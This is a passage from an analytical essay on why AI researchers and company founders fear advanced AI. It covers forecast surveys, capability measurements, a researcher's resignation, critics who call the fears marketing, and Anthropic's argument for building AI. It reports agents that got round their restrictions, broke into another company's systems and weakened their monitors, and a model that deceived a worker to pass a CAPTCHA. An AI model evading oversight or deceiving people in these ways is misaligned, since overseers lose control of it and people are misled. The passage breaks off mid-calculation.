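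The wording of a question can change forecasts more than anything that happens between surveys. In 2023, people asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence said 17 years on average, while the answers of people asked for the probability by particular years implied 34. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. The 13-year shift between surveys is probably real, since the questions stayed the same, but the dates themselves are not very reliable.

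Estimates of extinction risk also depended on how the question was worded. The median chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. When a different group estimated the chance that this would happen *because people could not control AI*, the median was 10%. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a much larger effect in a 2023 study of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a figure 750,000 times lower.

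Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that asking such questions promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics also declined, the results would be too gloomy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, and that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the worry about who took part, but it doesn't address the worry that a question about extinction puts the idea into people's heads. AI Impacts also concedes that some respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

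Even so, a typical AI researcher is far less worried than the people who attend public events on the subject. At one such event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60% before anyone had spoken (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). Of the researchers who answered the question in 2023, 55% thought other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

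### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so they can't show how researchers reacted to later developments.

There is strong new evidence that AGI is coming sooner. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models could manage up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software, and computers can check the answers, which makes them easier for AI than much ordinary work. But the models can also do things that almost no person can. In September 2026, OpenAI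 announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

Evidence about danger is harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that in July, agents OpenAI was training broke into another AI company's systems and coordinated with one another, although OpenAI had not given them internet access. In other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the system that monitored them. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

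Before these cases, the idea that a machine might get round its restrictions to finish a task rested mostly on argument. Now there are examples from both ordinary work and experiments. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because a company that runs more agents and publishes more of its failures will report more cases even if each agent behaves better than earlier ones.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's safety claims is more informative. Anthropic had said that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

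If METR is right that the risk was low in July 2026 because models' capabilities were still limited, the evidence about timing matters even more. METR's own measurements suggest that those capabilities are growing very fast. This doesn't prove that more capable models will be misaligned, but it does mean that the low risk in July 2026 is no reason to expect a low risk in 2028.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that concern is common among people who can see the newest models. It is weaker evidence that they had changed their minds, since many may already have been worried when they took the job, as Anthropic's founders were.

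It would be easier to tell whether new evidence changed people's minds if forecasters said in advance what would change them. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, how they would respond to hypothetical test results. One question was what would follow if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027. Eighteen people are too few to generalize from, but a larger study would make it harder for people to decide afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

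### Why people listened to Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV reported this as "within the next decade", which allows several more years.

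Coxon's post quickly reached millions of views, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026). Yet its central claim was old. In 2011 Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century, and in 2015 Altman had written about the end of humanity. Other researchers had also resigned with warnings, and Nikitas (2026) lists nine of them in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*.

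The timing of Coxon's resignation made the warning easier to take seriously. Coxon resigned on the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, and a few days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of such rapid progress. The break-in by OpenAI's agents had happened less than three months earlier. A reader who would have dismissed the warning as science fiction in 2015 could now connect it to that week's news.

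Coxon was also credible. His job had been to train the models, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), so he had no professional interest in exaggerating the importance of safety research. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His agreement is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that such fears are just marketing.

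All this makes it likely that Coxon was sincere. It adds less to what is known about the danger, because he was mostly reporting his colleagues' beliefs, and Amodei had been giving interviewers his own estimate for years. Hubinger's admission was more useful because he was in a position to know whether a plan existed.

Coxon's change of mind was narrower. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and later resigned. The Greek site Newsit reports that he still thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He was also one of more than a thousand people who signed a joint statement, apparently the July letter, calling for governments to make a slowdown possible.

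### The sceptics' case

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and saw the same evidence in 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99%.

Part of LeCun's case, as he told the Financial Times in October 2023, is that it was premature to worry before anyone had a design for a machine that could learn as well as a cat. In his view, language models do not understand the physical world and cannot really plan. This no longer holds up as a general account of what AI can't do, since AI agents now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. He could still be right about physical skills, but an AI does not need them to break into a computer.

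Faster progress does not affect the rest of LeCun's case, which is about danger. Like Andreessen, he thinks that machines need not share the motives that evolution gave people, and he adds that engineers can give them different goals and build in limits. He is probably right that intelligence alone does not make a machine want power. Hinton would reply that a machine could seek control because control is useful for whatever it was built to do. The agents in OpenAI's reports had no evolutionary history either, and some of them still got around their limits. The dispute therefore depends on whether engineers can build limits that hold, and the recent cases are some evidence against LeCun on that point.

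In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves. They say there are three ways to justify a forecast. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. An astronomer can work out an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. This leaves personal judgement, and they see no evidence that AI experts or good forecasters have any special skill at judging an event like this one. Such judgements are also impossible to check, because if one person says 1%, another says one in a million, and nothing happens, neither has been shown to be wrong.

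They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, because citizens are entitled to reasons they can examine for themselves. The survey results support this conclusion, since answers that can shift 750,000-fold with a change of wording are not much like measurements. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

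Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies equally to LeCun's estimate of zero. Someone who says we can't know the probability has no grounds for acting as if it were negligible. AI Impacts similarly argues that every policy, including doing nothing, is a bet on some guess about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments should prefer measures that would be worth having whatever the probability, such as better defences against cyberattacks. That is sensible advice, but those measures would not be enough if Hinton turned out to be right.

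The objection also weakens the 20% chance that AGI would be catastrophic, which is close to a pure guess, more than it weakens the chance of AGI by 2050. The 2050 estimate is a guess too, but people can check it against new measurements every few months, and AI has mostly done better on those than they expected. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the technology, conceded in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that generative AI works better than most people expected.

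### Whom the explanation fits

Bengio comes closest to fitting the explanation that new evidence changed people's minds. He was calm before he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4, but within months of seeing them he was alarmed and said why. The explanation also fits Hinton's change of mind about when advanced AI would arrive, but he had been gloomy about the outcome since at least 2015. In 2023, many less famous researchers also changed their minds about the date, though as a group they did not become more afraid.

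New evidence is a poor explanation for the views of most of the people who started and funded the AI companies. Legg, Altman, Musk and Tallinn all described the danger years before ChatGPT was released. Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument rather than a new AI system. Governments learned more about the danger in 2023, and several then put less emphasis on it. Nobody has published what most of the employees who signed the July letter previously believed.

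People also can't use new evidence to excuse what they did after they saw it. Hinton left Google and Bengio signed the letter asking laboratories to pause, but Microsoft kept funding OpenAI.

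## Did the warnings create the industry, or the industry the warnings?

Altman and Musk warned about AI before OpenAI existed, and Legg did so when DeepMind was less than a year old. The warnings and the companies developed together, and writers disagree about which produced the other. Some think people who warned about superintelligence inspired others to build it. Some think the companies invented or exaggerated the danger to make their products sound powerful. Others trace both the hopes and the fears about AI to a single ideology.

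The answer affects who owes an explanation to whom. If the warnings sped up the development of advanced AI, the people who gave them share some responsibility for the danger. If the companies made the danger up, there was no risk of extinction for anyone to accept.

### How a warning can backfire

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the people most afraid of superintelligence have done more than anyone else to hasten it. He studies industrial economics and was putting this worry to the campaigners as early as 2013. His argument goes roughly like this:

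1. The campaigners told rich and ambitious people that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful.
2. They added that it would probably destroy humanity unless its builders first solved a very hard engineering problem.
3. People who believe that a technology will decide the future want to have it, or at least to keep it from somebody worse. So they started companies.
4. The companies hired people whom the campaigners had inspired, and competed with one another, so AI advanced faster.
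5. If the campaigners now persuade governments too, governments will develop AI for their armed forces instead of stopping it.

The argument depends on its third step, which the companies' early history supports. Thiel was already giving money to Yudkowsky's institute when he became DeepMind's first investor. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI, and Musk and Sutskever both signed the open letter on safety that came out of it. Within a year they had co-founded OpenAI. Altman followed the same reasoning in his email to Musk in May 2015. He doubted that anyone could stop AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to build it first.

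Landau-Taylor also blames the campaigners for supplying AI laboratories with staff. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. He says that its leaders began inviting the heads of the laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences in 2015, and that leading campaigners did not publicly criticise the laboratories until 2022.

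Landau-Taylor thinks they should have seen the harm coming, because he did. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time, why they wanted to publicise the danger when doing so might encourage people to speed up the research. Both already knew the argument and agreed this could well happen. Neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm. He admits he got one thing wrong. He had imagined a race against foreign governments, but the race that came was between American companies looking for profit.

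This is one critic's memory of conversations twelve years earlier. If he remembers them correctly, the two leaders foresaw that their campaign might make things worse, and accepted that risk. They could have reasonably defended that choice to him, because hardly anyone with money or power was thinking about superintelligence in 2013, and a movement can't recruit people to reduce a danger it never mentions. Silence was also risky if somebody was going to build AGI anyway without having heard of the problem.

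His prediction about governments has come half true. The American government decided to win the race, and its Defense Department hired the laboratories. But the president at the time called the fears a hoax, so the warnings can hardly have made him want AI. Governments, and perhaps entrepreneurs, can want a powerful technology without anyone frightening them into it.

Landau-Taylor saw no reason to think AGI was coming soon, so he was accusing the campaigners of failing by their own standards, not of endangering anybody. He also argued that slowing AI down would gain nothing because American institutions were getting worse. But most people who want more time want it for alignment research, which can progress even while governments decline.

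### Altman's compliment

Altman has agreed with the main point of this argument. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside mainstream opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) interpreted this as retaliation, because two months earlier Yudkowsky had more or less blamed people like Altman for the coming end of humanity.

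Altman was probably trying, at least in part, to annoy Yudkowsky by crediting him with helping to bring about what he most dreads. Doing so also spreads the responsibility. But the claim about DeepMind is accurate, since Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to Thiel. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check, because Altman didn't say in 2015 that he was following Yudkowsky.

Altman did recommend a book that owed a lot to Yudkowsky. In the first of his two blog posts, he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) the best thing he had seen on the subject. Luke Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, was one of seven people who read Altman's drafts. Musk had told his Twitter followers in August 2014 that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

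Bostrom took arguments that had mostly circulated on mailing lists and blogs, including the orthogonality thesis, and put them into a book from a university press. He also argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might get so far ahead that it could shape the whole future. That argument is a warning, but it would also interest someone who hoped to build one first.

The book can't have given either man the idea of AGI. Musk had invested in DeepMind two years earlier. Altman had written on his blog in February 2014, months before the book came out, that artificial general intelligence might work and, if it did, would be the biggest development in technology ever. Bostrom seems more likely to have given them a fuller account of what could go wrong, just after Google bought DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk was alarmed by how much of the world's AI talent Google employed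 and urged Sutskever to leave for OpenAI as a counterweight.

### Would AI have come anyway?

Even if the warnings led people to start OpenAI, AI might have advanced just as quickly without it. Several of the most important steps had nothing to do with the campaigners.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Allowed five guesses per picture, it was wrong about 15% of the time, and the runner-up about 26%. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. Google, which had started its own neural-network laboratory, Google Brain, in 2011, then bought Hinton's small company. While working at Google, Sutskever helped show that neural networks could also handle words and sentences.

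In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. They described the transformer, a network design that compares every word in a passage with every other word at once, instead of reading them in order. This made it practical to train networks on far more text. They tested it mainly on translation and did not mention superintelligence. Later chatbots, including OpenAI's, are built on the transformer.

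Two other steps more plausibly depended on people who were worried about AI. One is DeepMind's survival. In 2010 few investors would have funded a company whose stated aim was general intelligence, and Thiel had heard the case for general intelligence from the people who feared it. Without DeepMind, Google would not have owned the laboratory that alarmed Musk, and OpenAI might never have started.

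The other is OpenAI's bet on scale. Its researchers built far larger versions of Google's design. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had the year before. Google had more computers and researchers but did not push language models as far so early. It announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but still had not released it widely when ChatGPT came out. Even OpenAI hesitated, and Willison cites a Forbes report that it nearly didn't release ChatGPT.

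But "OpenAI did it first" is a long way from "nobody else would have done it". Suppose OpenAI had never existed, and that in any given year there was a 30% chance of another laboratory making the same bet. The chance that nobody had made it after ten years would be:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

On these figures, the average wait would be a little over three years, so OpenAI made large language models arrive about three years early, but they were almost certain to arrive anyway. If the yearly chance was only 5%, there would be a 60% chance that nobody would have tried within ten years, and OpenAI would deserve most of the credit or blame.

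I think the higher figure is closer to the truth. The transformer was public, several companies had the money to enlarge it, and computing got cheaper every year, so the bet became less risky over time. Cheaper computing would also have helped a late starter catch up, so an initial three-year delay might have shrunk to one or two years by now.

One or two years could still matter a great deal to people trying to solve alignment before AGI arrives. But the worried founders also brought safety researchers into their companies. If AI had come a little later, from people who had never heard of alignment, the extra time might have been wasted. Landau-Taylor dismisses the companies' talk of safety as platitudes, so he has little to weigh against the lost time. Anyone who thinks the safety work had some value has to weigh the two, and nobody knows how to do that precisely.

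But if the campaigners excuse themselves by saying that AI would have come anyway, they have to accept the same excuse from Altman.

### Fear as advertising

Many critics of the industry think this history takes the companies' fears too seriously. After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 put extinction back in the news, the British science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that people who work in AI are less reliable on this subject than outsiders. He made the case at greater length in the magazine Prospect, arguing that the technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who make things other people cannot understand, which implies that AI must be very dangerous. He thinks enthusiasts and prophets of doom are more alike than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's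 great power.

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and only adds that they are frightening. If a firm claims that its advertisements can control people's minds, a critic who warns about mind control gives the firm free publicity by repeating its claim. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI. Vinsel was complaining about critics more than companies. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he criticized them again in 2024, because academics who deplored technology's harms kept studying whatever was newest instead of what was already hurting people.

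An AI company can both promote its product and warn about it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and failures. According to the card, the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have retold the story many times. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and help that humans gave the model. It suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

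Investors are one audience for the advertising. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of existential risk draws attention to AI, much as a celebrity's attempt to suppress a photograph makes more people look at it. The institute says the warnings make flawed systems seem all-powerful and feed the idea that America must get them before China, and that people vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Landau-Taylor, who shares little of the institute's politics, makes much the same argument.

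Legislators are another audience for the warnings. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* claims that Altman pushed the idea of superintelligence hard once governments began discussing regulation after ChatGPT's release. A law about future superintelligence need not cover copyright, electricity or jobs. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks executives want to frighten lawmakers into adopting rules that the companies write and that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. He allows that some engineers are sincerely scared, but thinks they have fooled themselves.

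One reply is that companies with dangerous products usually deny the danger, as tobacco firms did for decades when they disputed that cigarettes cause cancer. Critics can answer that causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette sound impressive, whereas a machine that could overthrow humanity sounds capable of ordinary work too. The computer scientist Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling" and says it is a choice. He wants the companies to explain what their products are good for, justify the costs, and promise not to cause existential damage. That promise is reasonable to ask for, but a company that can't tell whether its next model will be safe could not honestly make it.

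### Who started it, and who profits now

AI companies did not invent the fear of AI, whatever they have done with it. Katja Grace, the lead author of the surveys of AI researchers, wrote *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* after people had condescendingly told her otherwise. In it she gives her own history. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why his plan to work on the danger was a good one. In 2009 she stayed for some months with people who shared his worry; there were about twenty such people in the area south of San Francisco. DeepMind started the next year. At a retreat in Britain in 2013, effective altruists heard a debate over whether to prioritise global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk, and on balance moved towards extinction risk. In 2014 she studied whether preparing for the danger so early was useful, since most people around her thought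 AI was at least a decade from being dangerous. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

Other documents support her memoir, which readers might otherwise doubt because she was so close to the movement. They include Yudkowsky's dated web pages and the much earlier papers of Wiener and Good. Ball himself says that the claims behind the panic of 2026 were not new. People can also imagine that a technology will ruin them without anyone promoting the idea for profit. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) quotes an old history of mining on whether the misuse of metal will send humanity down "the steep slope of perdition", a fear from which no mining company stood to gain.

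AI companies could exaggerate the risks of AI without having invented them. One reader of Grace's post thought it obvious that the companies hadn't invented AI risk, but when it came to whether they were using it, wrote "I can't immediately say no!" Another reader noticed that the leaders of the three biggest AI companies all talk about the danger at least a little, although people seldom believe things that cost them money. These warnings may cost the companies less than it seems, because a warning about superintelligence implies that the technology is well worth investing in, even though it doesn't sound self-serving.

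If that were the main reason for the warnings, the people with the most to sell should warn the most, but they mostly haven't. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and the following September he published an essay on the future of AI that did not mention extinction. SpaceX left extinction out of the risks it described to shareholders.

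This evidence damages the critics' case less than it seems to. Microsoft already has the world's attention, and a young company might gain more from sounding dangerous. Altman may also have dropped the subject when it stopped being useful. But critics who offer these explanations need to say in advance what a sincere company would do. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI. A commentator for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed this as more "fear, uncertainty and doubt", meant to manufacture public trust. If asking for a pause and keeping quiet both count as marketing, it is hard to see what a company could say that would count against the theory.

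Private messages are more revealing because they aren't written for customers. Altman wrote to Musk about whether humanity could stop AI months before OpenAI had a name, let alone a product. But on 1 October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that part of the company's approach would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison quotes the email, which came out during Musk's lawsuit. It shows that Altman was thinking about how to keep competitors out, which is what Bode and others suspect him of wanting from regulation. It doesn't show that he was faking his fears.

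Ball's claim that insiders are less reliable is partly right. They have money and reputations at stake, and a career among excited colleagues prepares them poorly for judging probabilities. But Axios points out that the laboratories use new models weeks before the public does, and see early data on later ones months ahead. So insiders should know better than Ball what the models can do, though not necessarily how they will affect humanity. Ball also says that the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth. If so, they are sincere, and the dispute is again about whether they are right.

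The critics have lost ground on the question of what the machines can do. The AI Now Institute relied on a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2025, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) called a smarter-than-human machine "a dream, unmoored from reality". Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The companies were not simply making up the power of what they were building, though this result isn't AGI and doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

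### One ideology for hope and fear?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think that the argument between optimists and pessimists hides how much they agree. In 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, they coined an acronym for seven movements that they regard as one bundle:

- **Transhumanism**
- **Extropianism**, the programme of the Extropians, who wanted to settle space and become or create new kinds of minds
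- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- **Cosmism**, which has much the same hopes as extropianism
- **Rationalism**, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think clearly
- **Effective altruism**
- **Longtermism**, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

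According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that so many organisations set out to build AGI because the goal grew out of the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that racist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports their view that ideas of utopia and apocalypse come from the same thinking. Torres has said that even effective altruists and the accelerationists who want AI as fast as possible have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

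The genealogy has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. The groups also shared members and funders. Yudkowsky was an Extropian before he founded his institute, Thiel and Tallinn funded both the institute and DeepMind, and effective altruists funded both OpenAI and Anthropic.

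The physicist and writer Adam Becker sees the same overlap without using the acronym. Lawfare's discussion of his work describes a vision loosely shared by Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil. They hoped that AI would help humanity turn stars and galaxies into resources, or feared that a runaway AI would use humanity as the resource. Someone who thinks a machine could rearrange the galaxy has reason for both hope and fear, which counts against the suspicion that these people were contradicting themselves.

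Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the TESCREAL bundle, though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delaying it leads to deaths. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the two men share several assumptions: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in voting, a similarity that a medieval peasant would notice.

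But Brennan argues that people can share assumptions without sharing an ideology, and that Torres too often writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. In its guide to the original paper for general readers, Globaia similarly cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI.

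Torres also thinks longtermism is dangerous because it could justify sacrificing people alive today for trillions who might live in the future. Brennan replies that people work on AI because they think it may kill everyone within a few decades, and that hardly anyone does so for a tiny chance of saving trillions. You don't need an unusual philosophy to worry about everyone dying, and Torres would presumably worry too if they thought AI might cause it that soon. Torres already supports a moratorium on AI research, as Yudkowsky does, though for largely different reasons.

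Brennan seems to me right about the danger and too quick to dismiss the rest. People can use "safety" as an excuse for ignoring those whom AI already harms, regardless of what anyone believed about eugenics in 1957. But we can't judge whether an idea is true by its ancestry. The acronym also covers people who want opposite things, so we can't use it to predict whether a member will try to build AGI or to stop it.

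The bundle leaves out too many of the people who feared AI. Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy were not transhumanists, and Bengio became afraid only after years of ignoring people who were. The bundle explains even less of the investment in AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer wanted to invest because Google was ahead, and the American government wanted an advantage over China. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* is more accurate when it says that definitions of AGI have suited either the finances of the people who wrote them or the mystique of a fringe ideology. Both were true at OpenAI, where Sutskever used to lead staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and an agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profit.

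### What would tell the three histories apart?

Each of these accounts may be right about a different period. Shared beliefs explain a good deal about the small circle of the 1990s and 2000s. The warnings seem to have mattered most between 2010 and 2015, when DeepMind and OpenAI were looking for money and people. The companies could use fear as advertising only after they had products to sell.

Better evidence could still settle part of this question. The investors who turned DeepMind down would be the best witnesses to whether the warnings hastened AI. If those who had never read Yudkowsky refused because general intelligence sounded mad, the company did depend on worried people. If they refused because the terms were poor, someone else would probably have funded it eventually. Chinese laboratories built large language models after OpenAI had shown that they worked, so their success, in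 a country where Yudkowsky had far fewer readers, is weak evidence of when anyone would have taken the initial risk.

The advertising theory is the easiest to test. A researcher could compare the dates of each company's public warnings with the dates of its funding rounds and of hearings that might have led to regulation. If the warnings intensified before a sale and disappeared from private email, that would be strong evidence of marketing. The emails that courts have released so far show real fear in 2015 and a keen interest in beating competitors by 2022, but lawyers chose them, and they cover only a few people at one company.

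Someone could test the claim about a shared ideology by asking a large sample of AI researchers and investors which of the seven sets of beliefs they hold and how much they want AGI. If Gebru and Torres are right, believers should want it much more than equally well-informed people who reject all seven. If both groups want it equally, salaries, curiosity and competition are probably enough to keep the race going.

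## Is it inconsistent to build what you think may destroy humanity?

Émile Torres thinks that people who feared the race to build AGI should have stayed out of it. In a 2024 Salon essay, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres points out that Tallinn called AGI by far the biggest risk of the century and put money into DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk signed the letter asking for a six-month pause in early 2023 and announced xAI four months later. Torres borrows Noam Chomsky's 2002 remark that if the American government wanted to reduce terror, there was one easy way to do it: "stop participating in it". Torres also compares the people who started the race, and then offer to advise governments about it, to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain.

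The comparison with terror leaves out competition. If an AI company closes, its staff, chips and customers may go to a rival, whereas there is usually nobody waiting to bomb a village when a government stops. A fisherman can consistently want a limit on everyone's catch and keep fishing until there is one, because stopping alone would leave the fish to the other boats. Musk could make a similar argument about signing the letter and then starting a company.

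Torres thinks this reply comes from people who consider themselves cleverer than everybody else. They may well be vain, but if they are right that someone less careful would build AGI anyway, staying out would not make anyone safer.

### The replacement argument

Anthropic has explained this reasoning more fully than any other company. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, a document about how Anthropic wants its AI to behave, acknowledge that the company is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet". The argument has five steps:

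1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. How dangerous it is will depend on how its builders go about it.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
4. A careful company can do more good with the most advanced models than without them.
5. The harm we do by speeding up the race is smaller than this good.

If all five are true, joining the race lowers the risk, so a person who fears AI has a reason to build it.

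Dario Amodei has argued that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

The fourth step is less obvious, but Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for it. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having two models debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

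These are good reasons for careful people to have access to advanced models, but they don't show that careful people must build and sell them. Outside researchers could do much of the same work if the companies gave them access. When Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic in 2021, they had little reason to expect such access.

In his notes, Andy Matuschak found Anthropic's essay unpersuasive because it hardly discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees all gain from going faster, so a claim that they will resist the temptation needs a long defence. He also asked why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety research.

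Amodei answers the second complaint with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If this works, Anthropic can make its rivals safer without overtaking them. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name whichever practice they think will please their new employer. His larger objection is that a leading company draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

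### When does joining help?

Suppose a careless company is in the lead, and there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if it builds AGI first. A careful company would bring the chance down to 10%. A new careful company enters the race and has a 20% chance of taking the lead. The overall risk is now:

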